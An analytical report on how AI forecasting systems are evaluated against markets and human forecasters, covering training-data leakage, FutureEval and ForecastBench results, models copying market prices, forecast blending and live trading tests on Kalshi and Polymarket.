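The most thorough remedy is to train a model only on text from before the forecast date. *DatedGPT* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes twelve models trained from scratch, one for each year from 2013 to 2024, using only web pages that a crawler had collected by then. The second stage of training, which teaches a model to follow instructions, could also have leaked later information, because people or newer models usually write the examples. The researchers had a newer model write them but restricted it to words from a document of the right year, plus connecting words such as "and" or "which".

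Yan and colleagues used these models to measure how much knowledge of the future improves backtest results. The models classified 61,290 company news headlines as good or bad for the share price, and the researchers simulated a portfolio that bought shares with good news and sold those with bad news. When the model trained up to the previous year classified each year's headlines, the portfolio's Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, was 3.20. When the 2024 model classified the headlines from every year, the ratio rose to 3.65, and a researcher who tested only that model would have mistaken the increase for skill.

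Models like these are too weak to replace the ones that people want to test. Each has 1.3 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading model, and the 2024 version scored 23.7% on MMLU, a broad exam with four options per question, which is about the same as guessing. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) describes another series, including a model trained on no text from after 1999, which leaves more than two decades of events to test it on. The paper also presents its models as a way to measure leakage in models of similar size, not as competitors to current ones. A small model may retain far less information about past events than a large one, so researchers could measure much less leakage this way than a leading model has.

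## Live tournaments between AI systems and human forecasters

A live tournament avoids leakage and lets AI systems compete with people, who can't take part in a backtest. In mid-2025 a team of professional forecasters clearly beat the ten best bots on Metaculus. By the summer of 2026 the professionals' lead had become too small to distinguish from luck.

### How FutureEval works

These results come from FutureEval's seasonal tournament, which Metaculus has run in some form since 2024 and now offers $50,000 in prizes each season. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes how the tournament worked in early 2026.

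Between January and April, Metaculus released a new question every two hours and closed it to bots after an hour and a half. Typical questions were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public before March 15. Just over half had yes-or-no answers, and the rest required a number or a choice from a list. Outside developers entered 111 of the 173 bots, and Metaculus entered the rest.

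Ten Pro Forecasters answered a random sample of about a third of the questions. They had three days for each question, and could see and discuss each other's forecasts. The bots had the last hour and a half of those three days. Metaculus scored the forecasts in place when the question closed, so both sides could use the same news. Neither side could see the other's forecasts, so the bots couldn't copy the Pros, though they could still copy a market price they found online.

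Metaculus then formed one team of all ten Pros and another of the ten bots that ranked highest on questions the Pros hadn't answered. Ranking the bots on the questions both groups answered would have favored bots that got lucky on those questions, making the bot team look better than it was.

On a Yes/No question, a team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. The bot team's head-to-head score is

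100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability)

where both probabilities are for the outcome that actually happened. Suppose the bots' median is 60% and the Pros' is 70%. If the answer is Yes, the bots score 100 × ln(0.6/0.7) = −15.4. If it is No, the bots gave that outcome 40% and the Pros gave it 30%, so the bots score +28.8. An average of zero over all the questions means that the teams did equally well.

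Here is the bot team's average score in each season with a Pro comparison:

| Season | Bot team's score | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

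The last interval is an approximation based on the p-value of 0.935 in Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026). If the Pros gave the actual outcome a 70% probability, a score of −20 means the bots typically gave it about 57%, and a score of −0.26 means they typically gave it 69.8%.

The bots improved by almost 19 points between mid-2025 and early 2026. That is about four times the standard error of the change, so luck is a very unlikely explanation. It is unclear exactly when they improved, because the series has no Pro comparison for the second half of 2025.

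The earlier decline, from −11.3 to −20.03, doesn't show that bots were getting worse. The intervals overlap so much that Metaculus could find no trend in those four seasons. Metaculus also added numerical and multiple-choice questions in 2025, which the bots struggled with, after using only Yes/No questions in 2024. The Pros may have improved too, and those Metaculus asked said learning to work as a team had helped them more than AI tools had. A simple bot that used GPT-4o throughout fell from 4th of 55 bots to 82nd of 96, which suggests that its rivals were getting better.

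### Why "not significantly different" doesn't mean "equal"

The summer's p-value of 0.935 means that if the teams were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap of at least 0.26, in either direction, in 93.5% of such tournaments. It is not the probability that the teams were equally good. The result gives no reason to think one team is better, but it doesn't rule out a difference. A tournament with only five questions would usually show no significant difference either, even between forecasters of very different skill.

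To show that two teams are about equal, a tester has to decide how large a gap would matter, and then show that a gap that large is implausible. Suppose a gap of up to five points doesn't matter. Five points is roughly the difference between giving the actual outcome 70% and giving it 67%. The spring interval just fits within five points of zero on both sides. The summer interval doesn't, so the summer result is weaker evidence that the teams are equal, even though its score was closer to zero.

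Metaculus warned that the spring result "should not be confused with a tie". The two teams shared only 99 questions. If the Pros' true lead was 1.25 points and scores varied as much as they did that season, it would take about 840 shared questions for the lead to reach twice its standard error.

An average near zero can also hide differences between the teams. In spring, the Pros had the better forecast on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The bots scored better than the Pros on numerical questions and worse on the other types. Some of that may be because bots submit a whole probability distribution through software, while people have to draw one by clicking on a screen. Some developers exploited this by putting all their probability on whole numbers when only a whole number could be right. Metaculus changed the format of such questions when it found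 them.

### Individual rankings and large teams

Metaculus also ranks Pros and bots individually on the questions they share. In the second quarter of 2025, all ten Pros finished above every bot. In spring 2026, nine of the ten did, and two bots beat the tenth. By summer, the Pros still held the top four places but only six of the top ten, according to Wilson.

These rankings make the Pros look stronger than the team scores do. One likely reason is that the Pros can read each other's forecasts. Each Pro's forecast already reflects some of the group's knowledge, so taking the median helps them less than it helps bots that worked separately. In spring, the best bot scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. For the same reason, the nine Pros who finished above every bot should not be counted as nine independent results.

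Ranking by total score also favors forecasters who answer every question. The bot Preseen-Chestnut answered 71 of the 99 shared questions in spring and finished 15th. Its average score per question was the fifth highest, ahead of six of the ten Pros, though it may have been lucky in which questions it did not answer.

Adding more bots to a team helps only up to a point. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros, while a team of the top ten scored −0.26. The larger team did worse mainly because a team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. If ten excellent bots forecast 80% and most of the other 264 forecast about 60%, the team's forecast will be about 60%. Combining forecasts works best when the errors are unrelated and cancel out, but many bots use the same few models and news services, so they probably make many of the same mistakes.

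FutureEval compares the Pros with specialized forecasting systems rather than with chatbots asked for a probability. Metaculus enters its own simple bots, which typically search for news, give a model a standard prompt five times and combine the answers. The best of these placed second in the second quarter of 2025 but only 18th in spring 2026, when no simple bot made the top ten. The spring winner, GreeneiBot2, ran several research processes in parallel and took screenshots of the web pages that would settle the question. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) puts general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind the specialized systems.

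### The Metaculus Cup

People and bots compete directly in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with 50 to 60 questions. The best bot came 25th in the Cup that ended in June 2025. In the next Cup, a bot from the startup Mantic came eighth out of 549, according to a news story reposted by the Guild of Scientific Troubadours as *computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes* (2025). It was the first bot to finish in the top ten. In spring 2026, a bot from the startup Preseen came third.

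Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Metaculus users gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup. In September, Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported that a bot had won, the first AI to do so.

A high rank in a large field is less impressive than it looks, because many entrants answer only a few questions. In spring 2026, one of Metaculus's simple bots came 33rd out of 1,130, in the top 3%. But only 54 entrants answered more than three quarters of the questions, and *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's own analyses, notes that the bot was also 33rd among those 54, which put it in the lower half of that group.

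First place also depends a lot on luck in a contest of this length. In July, Alexander compared the spring top ten with the summer standings and found that two people and two bots were in the top ten both times. Preseen-Chestnut had dropped to 40th. If each top ten were drawn at random from the same 54 regular competitors, about two would appear in both. An overlap of four suggests some skill, but luck could still play a large part.

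The number of bots near the top is better evidence than the win. On August 20, bots held five of the top ten places, including first, fourth and fifth. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) thinks that AI systems are now close to the best human forecasters. A year earlier, he argued that they couldn't compete. But he says the recent tournaments are "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions". This caveat is more notable because he works with Preseen and so has an interest in the AI systems' success.

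### ForecastBench and the claim of parity

ForecastBench compares AI systems, which answer new questions every two weeks, with superforecasters who answered theirs once, in July 2024.

Half the questions are dataset questions, which software generates from templates and data series. For example, one question might be whether a share price or an economic indicator will be higher on a given date than it is now. The data come from sources such as Yahoo Finance, the Federal Reserve's FRED database and ACLED, which records armed conflicts. The other half are market questions, taken from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. These more often concern one-off events, for which there is no data series.

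ForecastBench can compare the superforecasters with today's AI systems only indirectly, through older models on dataset questions and through the market price on market questions. Suppose the superforecasters beat market prices by 0.018 in 2024 and an AI beats them by 0.018 in 2026. ForecastBench would rate the two as equal, which is correct only if the markets were equally hard to beat in both years. If prices have become more accurate since 2024, the AI is the better forecaster.

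Bastani and colleagues reported that superforecasters led an earlier ForecastBench update, in which the best model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, whose median forecast still ranked first overall. The best AI system, from the company Cassi AI, and an anonymous entry both ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which the institute called a first for an AI system. On dataset questions, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters in preliminary results.

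The institute tested each leading system against the assumption that it was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters:

| System | One-sided p-value |
| --- | --- |
| Cassi AI | 0.41 |
| xAI, two submissions | 0.16 and 0.15 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.14 |

If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, the superforecasters would lead by at least this much 41% of the time, so their lead is no evidence that they are better. For Google DeepMind's system the figure is 14%, which is still too high to conclude that the superforecasters are better. But that result favors the superforecasters, so "likely reached parity" is a generous description. Cassi's position may also be partly due to luck, since it is the best of many submissions. FutureEval avoids this problem by using separate questions to pick its bot team.

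### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* replied that the race "ended two years ago", because the AI systems keep improving while the human forecasts have not changed since July 2024. The institute acknowledges that its last human forecasts date from 2024 and that the extrapolation from them "grows less reliable over time". It also concedes that the results may shift as more questions resolve, and that they are more consistent with parity between humans and AI than with an AI lead.

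Good Judgment also objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. Superforecasters usually discuss questions and revise their answers as news arrives, and the company cites experiments by the Good Judgment Project in which teams consistently did better than individuals. ForecastBench's human benchmark is a median of many forecasts, which provides some of the benefit of a team but none of the discussion. An AI that reaches parity with this benchmark might therefore still lose to a team of superforecasters who discuss the questions and update their forecasts.

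FutureEval is a useful check because its Pros make new forecasts each season and discuss the questions. When Good Judgment published its reply, it could still cite Metaculus's Pros as leading AI "by a large margin" in every competition. In the spring and summer results since then, the Pros are still ahead, but by very little. FutureEval and ForecastBench have different weaknesses, so their agreement makes it more likely that the best AI systems have come close to the best human forecasters, at least on short-term questions.

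Good Judgment's third complaint is that some market questions on ForecastBench are hardly different from dataset questions. Two of the institute's own examples asked whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which sports and climate databases help to answer. An AI can look up records and work out base rates much faster than a person, so these questions may favor it. The institute agrees that AI may have this advantage on dataset questions, and gives more weight to market questions for that reason. But a lead on market questions means less if many of them resemble dataset questions. Good Judgment adds that leading systems may be copying market prices.

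The company cites the Federal Reserve's September 2025 meeting as evidence that superforecasters still judge better. Its superforecasters kept the probability of a rate cut at 100%, while the market's probability was in the low 90s and that of an AI system tested by the Financial Times was at times below 90%. The Fed did cut rates, but when an event happens, a 100% forecast beats a 90% forecast by only 0.01 on the Brier score, and a single meeting isn't enough to show that 100% was the better forecast.

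Settling the dispute requires new human forecasts on the questions that AI systems are answering now. The institute promised a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026. It had apparently not reported the results by November 19, since Alexander, who had recently talked to its staff, still cited the July result as the evidence from ForecastBench. Good Judgment expects a new round only to "reset the clock" unless the design also changes. It would prefer a continuing contest with regular updates, several time horizons and questions nominated by public and private decision-makers.

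### What tournaments leave out

Tournament organizers need questions that will resolve soon and clearly. All of FutureEval's scored questions in spring 2026 were due to resolve by May, and Metaculus still had to annul 30 of the 327 it had asked. Someone deciding where to build a factory or which research to fund is more likely to care about the next ten years, and there is little evidence on whether skill at short-term questions carries over to long-term ones.

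Alexander asked two commercial AI systems for the chance that the US rate of colds and other respiratory infections would halve by 2040. One answered 7% and the other 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5% to 10%. These forecasts can't be scored until 2040, and agreement among them is no substitute for a score. The agreement is reassuring if they reached it independently, but they may all have relied on the same history of failed vaccines.

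Forecasts of rare events are hard to test even when the questions resolve quickly. Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance of happening in each question's period, and one forecaster says 1% while another says 2%. For an insurer, the second forecast doubles the expected loss. But the forecasters' expected Brier scores differ by only 0.0001, and that difference would reach twice its standard error only after about 1,600 independent questions, of which about 16 would resolve Yes. A seasonal tournament with a few hundred questions on ordinary subjects is too small to distinguish these forecasters.

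Decision-makers also ask conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if the Democrats won the next election. The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such questions around late 2025, and Alexander reports that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to believed that AI had improved since then but was still behind top superforecasters. Results from a new test should be available in early 2027. Until then, parity with human forecasters on ordinary questions is weak evidence that AI can compare policies.

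A good general forecasting record also may not carry over to questions about AI progress. Alexander writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of seven mathematical problems with a $1 million prize, by the end of the year, and it had solved one by November. A single surprise at 5% is weak evidence of bias, but repeated errors in the same direction suggest that the forecasters share one. Tournament rankings won't reveal a bias shared by people and AI systems, because everyone loses about the same number of points.

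Tournament scores miss some of what makes AI forecasts useful. De Neufville argues that decision-makers need to know why something is likely and what would change its chances, and that they need to explore many alternatives. Human teams are often too slow and expensive for this. One AI system answered Alexander's question about colds in five minutes for $8 and cited 212 sources. Metaculus scores only the probability, so a poor explanation doesn't lower a bot's score.

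## Whether an AI adds anything to the price it can see

An AI that looks up a contract's price and repeats it will match the market on every question. Its forecasts will be good, because market prices usually are, but they won't measure its own judgment. Many tests make this possible by putting the price in the AI's prompt or letting it search the web, where news articles quote the odds.

The best-known example is GPT-4.5 on ForecastBench, where models on the Tournament leaderboard receive the market price. Bastani and colleagues were surprised that GPT-4.5 led on market questions, since several newer models had joined the benchmark. They found that its forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. It repeated the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median distance from the price was half a percentage point.

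The correlation alone doesn't prove copying, because good forecasters agree about which events are likely and about half of ForecastBench's market questions have prices close to 0 or 1. The exact matches are much harder to explain without copying. They also leave little room for GPT-4.5's own judgment. If the prices had a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, a correlation of 0.994 would mean that its forecasts typically differed from them by about three points. Even if those forecasts had all been the true probabilities, they would have beaten the prices by only about 0.001 on the Brier score.

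Copying the market price can also hide progress. On market questions, the best models' Brier scores improved by 0.015 a year when their prompts included the price. On the Baseline leaderboard, which leaves the price out, they improved by 0.036 a year.

Dominus calculated that a program that repeated the price in its prompt would score 70.93 on the Brier Index, where always answering 50% scores 50. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no higher than 70.93. ForecastBench also runs its own models on identical questions with and without the price, and their median score was 68.1 with it and 51.5 without it. The price therefore accounted for nearly all of their apparent skill, and they would have scored higher by repeating it unchanged.

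But copying can't explain the best scores. Cassi AI's system beat the market by 0.022 and the superforecasters beat the market by 0.017, measured against prices about ten days newer than those in the prompt. Neither result is statistically significant after correcting for the 527 forecasters that Dominus tested. Dominus argues that these two don't need the correction because other people had already singled them out. That argument is less convincing for Cassi, which the Forecasting Research Institute had singled out for its high score on the same benchmark.

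### The Federal Reserve test

In July 2026 the Financial Times published a backtest comparing an AI system with the market and with superforecasters on Federal Reserve rate decisions from November 2024 onward. According to Good Judgment, an interested party, the AI did about as well as the market. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) likewise writes that AI systems do no better or worse than the market on interest rates, but doesn't name the test.

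The AI's explanations suggest that its forecasts drew on market prices. For the April 2026 meeting, it wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Before the September 2025 meeting, it listed Polymarket and the CME FedWatch Tool, which calculates the chance of a rate change from futures prices. Its forecast of the September cut was at times several points lower than the market's, so it wasn't simply repeating the market.

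The Fed normally meets eight times a year, so the test can have covered only about 14 decisions, far too few to show whether the AI was slightly better or worse than the market. The AI was also reading the market's forecast, so matching the market on these decisions is weak evidence of judgment.

Good Judgment argues that an AI anchored to market trackers will repeat the market's mistakes. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures traders swung toward expecting the Fed to stop raising rates. The company's superforecasters barely changed their forecasts, and they were right. This is one episode, chosen by the company, but it illustrates a sound general point that an AI can't correct a market's overreaction if it takes its probability from that market.

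### Hiding the price

The most direct test is to withhold the price and block the pages that quote it. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) did this in *AIA Forecaster*, using a system they built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Several AI agents each search the news and make a forecast. Another agent then looks for disagreements among the forecasts and searches again to settle them. The last step pushes the combined forecast away from 50%, because language models tend to be too cautious.

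The researchers tested the effects of search and prices on 76 ForecastBench market questions. They blocked the websites of the largest prediction markets, so the AI would see a price only if they supplied it:

| What the AI had | Brier score |
| --- | --- |
| No search, no price | 0.116 |
| Price only | 0.103 |
| Search only | 0.085 |
| Search and price | 0.075 |
| *The market price itself* | *0.096* |

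Without search, the AI's forecasts were less accurate than the price it was shown, scoring 0.103 against the price's 0.096 (lower is better). With search, the AI did better than the price even when it wasn't shown the price. That is the result one would hope for from an AI with judgment of its own, but 76 questions are too few to rule out luck. The test was also a backtest, so any information in the search results from after the forecast date would have helped the AI.

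The table also helps explain why some earlier studies found that search didn't improve AI forecasts. Seeing the price gave the AI about 42% of the benefit of searching, because the price already reflects much of the news. A study that supplies the price can therefore find almost no benefit from search, even when the search system is good.

Even when market websites are blocked, an AI may still see the price, because an article about the Fed may quote FedWatch and an article about an election may quote Polymarket. A stricter test would remove quoted odds from every page before the AI reads it. Bastani and colleagues expect the problem to grow as more capable models look for market prices without being told to.

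Prices can also influence a model before the test begins. Levy's model was trained on Polymarket prices, so it may have learned how traders usually price certain kinds of events. It would still have to forecast the outcome of a new question without seeing the price, but its forecasts might have the same biases as the traders', such as overestimating longshots.

Newer models come closer to the market's accuracy even when they can't search. Wang and colleagues compared eight models with the market price from about a minute before the forecast time. Without search, all eight did worse than the market, by 1.8 to 10.8 points on the Brier Index. The most accurate, Claude Opus 5.5, came within 1.8 points of the market with no price to copy. If the market's Brier score were 0.10, that gap would be a difference of about 0.012 in Brier score.

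The gap closed only when the models could search. Wang and colleagues suggest that searching let the models gather the same public information as the traders. The models that read the most pages, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, also improved the most, while Opus 5.5 read less than one page per question and improved by only 2.4 points. But the pages may have included quoted odds as well as news, and it is impossible to tell from a better score which of the two helped.

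### With neither news nor prices

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested how well six models could forecast from memory and reasoning alone, giving them only the text of 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions. On the roughly 1,500 questions that resolved after June 2025, four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192. Forecasting the base rate of about 32% on every question would have scored 0.216.

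The Claude models' forecasts therefore contained some information, but not much. The smaller of two Qwen models did worse than the base rate, and the larger did not differ significantly from it. Newer versions of Claude were no better than older ones, and Opus 4.6 was slightly worse than Opus 4.1.

Even this modest advantage may be overstated, because some of the models could have learned some outcomes of the later questions in training. Three of the four Claude models have listed training cutoffs after June 2025. The fourth, Opus 4.1, has a listed cutoff of March 2025 and had the best score, 0.183, so memorized outcomes probably don't explain the whole advantage.

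The study doesn't compare the models' forecasts with market prices, so it doesn't show how far apart they were. The models it tested are also several versions behind Opus 5.5. It is best read as a measure of how little those older models could forecast from the question alone.

### Blending the forecast with the price

An AI's forecasts can be less accurate than the market's and still contain information that the price lacks. They do if combining them with the price gives a more accurate forecast than the price alone.

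Suppose 20 contracts all trade at 50 cents. An AI gives ten of the events an 80% chance, and six of them happen. It gives the other ten a 20% chance, and four happen. The AI is right about which events are more likely, but much too confident. Now take a weighted average, with two thirds of the weight on the price and one third on the AI. This gives 60% for the first group and 40% for the second:

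| Forecast | First ten | Other ten | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Price | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| AI | 80% | 20% | 0.28 |
| Blend | 60% | 40% | 0.24 |

The AI loses to the market, yet the blend beats both of them.

More generally, let w be the AI's share of the blend, and let D be the average squared difference between the AI's forecast and the price. Then

blend's Brier score = (1 − w) × market's score + w × AI's score − w(1 − w) × D

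The first two terms are a weighted average of the separate scores. The last term is the benefit of combining forecasts that disagree. For a small share w, the blend beats the price exactly when the AI's Brier score is worse than the market's by less than D. In the example, the AI's score is worse by 0.03 and D is 0.3² = 0.09, so blending helps.

If the AI had instead moved each price up or down by 30 points at random, we would expect half of the events in each group to happen. Its Brier score would be 0.34, which is worse than the market's by exactly D. Mixing its forecasts with the market's prices, in any proportion, would not improve those prices, so an AI can't pass the test just by disagreeing with the market.

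Regressing the outcomes on both the price and the AI's forecast gives the best weights for blending the two. If the AI's weight is clearly above zero, its forecast contains information that the price lacks. The blend then has to be tested on questions that weren't used to choose the weights, because on the original questions it can't do worse than the price. The regression could have given the AI a weight of zero.

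This test is nearly useless for an AI that stays very close to the price, because the two differ too little to estimate the AI's weight. With 122 questions and typical differences of three points, as for GPT-4.5, the standard error of that weight would be roughly 0.8, so almost any weight between 0 and 1 would fit the data.

### What the blend showed on harder markets

Alur and colleagues applied this test to 322 contracts on politics, economics and technology that resolved in April and May 2025. They asked about each contract as of five dates, which made 1,610 questions. The AIA Forecaster had a Brier score of 0.126, worse than the market price's 0.111. But the blend, with about a third of the weight on the AI, scored 0.106, better than either alone. They calculated each question's blend using weights fitted to all the other questions.

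The five questions about each contract share an outcome, so they aren't independent. By a rough calculation, the AI's weight would still be nearly four standard errors above zero if the 1,610 questions counted as only 322. These scores also imply that the AI typically differed from the price by about 21 percentage points, similar to the 23 points in a later live test that hid the prices. The AI therefore can't have been copying the price closely.

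Some of the blend's advantage may still have come from a mechanical correction. Political prices tend to be too close to 50%, and the AIA Forecaster's last step pushes its forecasts away from 50%. Applying that step alone to a market price of 70% would give about 81%, and the regression might have given the forecaster weight for that. But the step can't move a price by more than about 12 points, so it can't account for most of the disagreement.

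The markets may also have been easier to improve on than the researchers' word "liquid" suggests. The researchers required only 5,000 contracts traded over a market's life, and traders may have staked no more than $5,000 in total on those contracts.

On the 76 ForecastBench questions, the regression gave the AI 87% of the weight, and blending in the price made its forecasts slightly worse. Alur and colleagues conclude that the price added nothing to the AI's forecast. But the AI's score in that comparison, 0.075, is the one it got after seeing the price, so the price may have added nothing because the AI had already used it.

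In the live test, the AI made forecasts in August 2025 on contracts that were still open, without seeing their prices. On the 64 that had closed by August 26, the AI scored 0.100 and the market 0.111 (lower is better). Using open contracts rules out leakage, but 64 questions are too few to distinguish such a small difference from luck. Without search, the AI scored 0.361, much worse than if it had answered 50% every time.

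*Forecasting Future Language (2026)* also finds that blending a model's forecast with the market price can beat the price alone. It studies contracts on whether a particular word will come up in a company's earnings call. The model sees the market's probability and evaluates it against relevant text before making its own forecast. These contracts suit a language model unusually well because the text of a company's earlier calls is good evidence of what its executives will say next. The result may therefore not extend to elections or wars.

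### A useful forecast may not be independent evidence

Using market prices is good forecasting practice. A person who ignored a well-informed price would usually forecast worse. The superforecasters on ForecastBench had the prices too, and one of them wrote that "the current market price of 36% is about right". The AIA Forecaster also did better when it could see the price, so it would be odd to forbid an AI from using prices in ordinary use.

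A forecast can be useful without being independent evidence. Suppose someone has no view about an event and starts at 50%. A market price implies a 70% chance, and an AI also forecasts 70%. If the AI copied the market, its forecast adds nothing, and the person should settle on 70%. If the AI reached 70% from entirely separate evidence, the two forecasts together support a higher probability. Each multiplies the odds by 7/3, which raises them from 1 to about 5.4, or a probability of about 84%.

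Most AI forecasts are only partly independent of the market price, because even an AI that never sees the price reads much of the same news as the traders. Agreement between them is partly a sign that they read the same articles. Asking several AI systems doesn't solve this, since they may all have found the same price.

Hiding the price tests how well an AI forecasts on its own, while blending its forecast with the price tests whether it adds anything to the price. An AI that never saw the price but always arrived at the same number would have excellent judgment and be valuable where no market exists, yet the blend would be no more accurate than the price alone. An AI that started from the price and made a few good corrections would improve the blend even if it forecast badly on its own, so it would be valuable to someone who already has the price.

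This matters most when people use an AI's record on market questions to justify trusting it elsewhere. A manufacturer that wants to know whether a supplier will deliver on time has no prediction-market price to show the AI. The AIA Forecaster's score of 0.085 with the price hidden is more relevant to that manufacturer than its 0.075 with the price. Even the 0.085 comes from questions public enough to have a market, and news about a single supplier is likely to be much harder to find.

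## AI systems tested on live markets, with and without money

Nobody knows the outcome of an open contract, so an AI tested on live markets can't have learned it in training or found it through a search. This can make a large difference to trading results. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which AI trading agents' Sharpe ratios fell by 51% to 62% once the test period moved past their training cutoffs. An AI on a live market also faces strong opponents. *Since Kalshi's Launch, Ordinary Users Have Lost Half a Billion Dollars* (Roosevelt Institute, 2026) reports that most people on Kalshi end up competing against professional traders. An AI that trades real money can also lose it through mistakes that a forecasting score doesn't measure, such as betting too much on a good forecast.

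More than half of Polymarket accounts lost money on the 2026 US midterms, according to CBS News' *Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms, report finds*. An AI that loses money therefore isn't necessarily worse than a typical trader. A more informative test is whether the AIs that forecast best also earned the most.

### Prediction Arena: six models with $10,000 each

*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six leading models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi from January 12 to March 9, 2026. Every 15 to 45 minutes, each model received current prices, its positions and its recent results. It could search the web, keep notes and buy either side of contracts from a fixed list of 29 series, on subjects from inflation to the Oscars. No model could put more than 15% of its account into one market, and no person could overrule a trade.

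All six lost money:

| Model | Trades | Settled positions won | Return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-4.7 | 361 | 30.9% | −16.0% |
| Grok 4.20 (early version) | 424 | 51.9% | −20.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 452 | 48.0% | −20.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 886 | 41.0% | −25.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 664 | 28.8% | −30.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 129 | 15.4% | −30.8% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that accuracy was the main reason some models did better than others. Five of the six finished in order of their win rates, but GLM-4.7 won fewer than a third of its settled positions and lost the least money. Win rate is also a poor measure of forecasting because it ignores the price paid. A trader who wins 31% of contracts bought at 20 cents makes a large profit, while one who wins 80% of contracts bought at 90 cents loses money. The study has no Brier scores to compare with the returns because it left the analysis of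 the models' probabilities to later work.

Trading costs probably explain part of the losses. The models could only accept prices that other traders offered, and the spread was often 2 to 5 cents. A model that buys at 50 cents and can resell only at 48 loses 4% of its stake before fees. Ten such trades, each using a tenth of the account, would lose about 4% of the account even if none of the model's forecasts were wrong. The models sold more than half of their positions before settlement, and only 19% to 32% of those early sales made a profit.

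The test was also much narrower than its list of 29 series suggests. Weather contracts made up 71% to 97% of each model's settled positions. The list included daily temperatures for only three cities (New York, Miami and Denver), or 171 readings over 57 days. Many of the 700 settled positions must therefore have depended on the same readings. Some of the other traders probably used professional weather models, while the AIs had a basic web search.

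Related bets can also make a short record misleading. By February 6, less than four weeks into the test, Grok 4.20 had turned its $10,000 into $11,555, a 15.5% profit, after 17 days of correct calls on weather and financial markets. Five days later, it lost 9% of its account in under six hours when several related positions settled against it, a loss that a test ending on February 6 would not have recorded.

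From February 9, the six models also traded real money on Polymarket, where they could search for any contract. They lost only 1.1% on average there. Zhang and colleagues see this as evidence that platform design matters, though they can't separate its effect from that of pricing differences. The models also traded less on Polymarket, which limits total account losses. Grok 4.1 Fast made no trades, and its 0% return was the best of the six. Grok 4.20 lost 1.85%, although it won 71.4% of its settled positions.

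The contrast with Kalshi may also be smaller than it looks. The study reports an average Kalshi loss of 22.6% over the same four weeks, but its account values imply a loss of about 12% from February 14 onward. Four newer models traded simulated money on both platforms for three days in March, and their Polymarket returns ranged from −10% to +6%. Three days are too few to draw conclusions from, and simulated orders go through even when no real trader would have taken the other side.

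### Prophet Arena: more accurate than the price, but still losing

Prophet Arena collects forecasts and calculates what they would have earned. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) used it to test 23 models on 1,367 Kalshi events that resolved before October 11, 2025. About three quarters were sports events. For each event, every model received the same news summaries and current market prices, then gave a probability for every contract. The researchers excluded forecasts from the last three hours before resolution, when access to breaking news matters more than judgment.

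To measure profit, they imagined spending $1 on every contract, on whichever side the model's forecast made look like the better value. A return of $1 would mean breaking even. Here are the five models that they highlight, along with the market price used as a forecast:

| Forecaster | Brier score | Return per $1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | $0.943 |
| *Market price* | *0.187* | *$0.899* |
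| Grok 4 | 0.189 | $0.864 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | $0.909 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 | $0.883 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 | $0.805 |

Profit tracked accuracy only loosely. GPT-5 came first on both measures and Llama last, but Grok 4 had the second-best Brier score of the five models and the second-worst return. The returns have margins of error of 4 to 10 cents, so the order of the middle three models could easily be luck. GPT-5, which could see the market price, had a better Brier score than the price did, but its lead was small compared with the 0.006 margin of error on each score.

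GPT-5 was at least about as accurate as the market, yet it would have lost nearly 6 cents of every dollar, partly because the betting rule required a bet on every contract. When a forecast and a price nearly agree, the trader has almost nothing to gain but still pays the spread.

The rule also put as much money on longshots as on close contests. Suppose a contract costs 2 cents, its true chance is 1%, and a model's forecast is 2.5%. The rule buys 50 Yes contracts for $1, which pay out 50 cents on average. The average loss is half the stake, although the model's expected Brier score is only about 0.0001 worse than the market's. The 1,367 events contained 72,136 contracts, or more than 50 per event, so a large share of the contracts were probably longshots.

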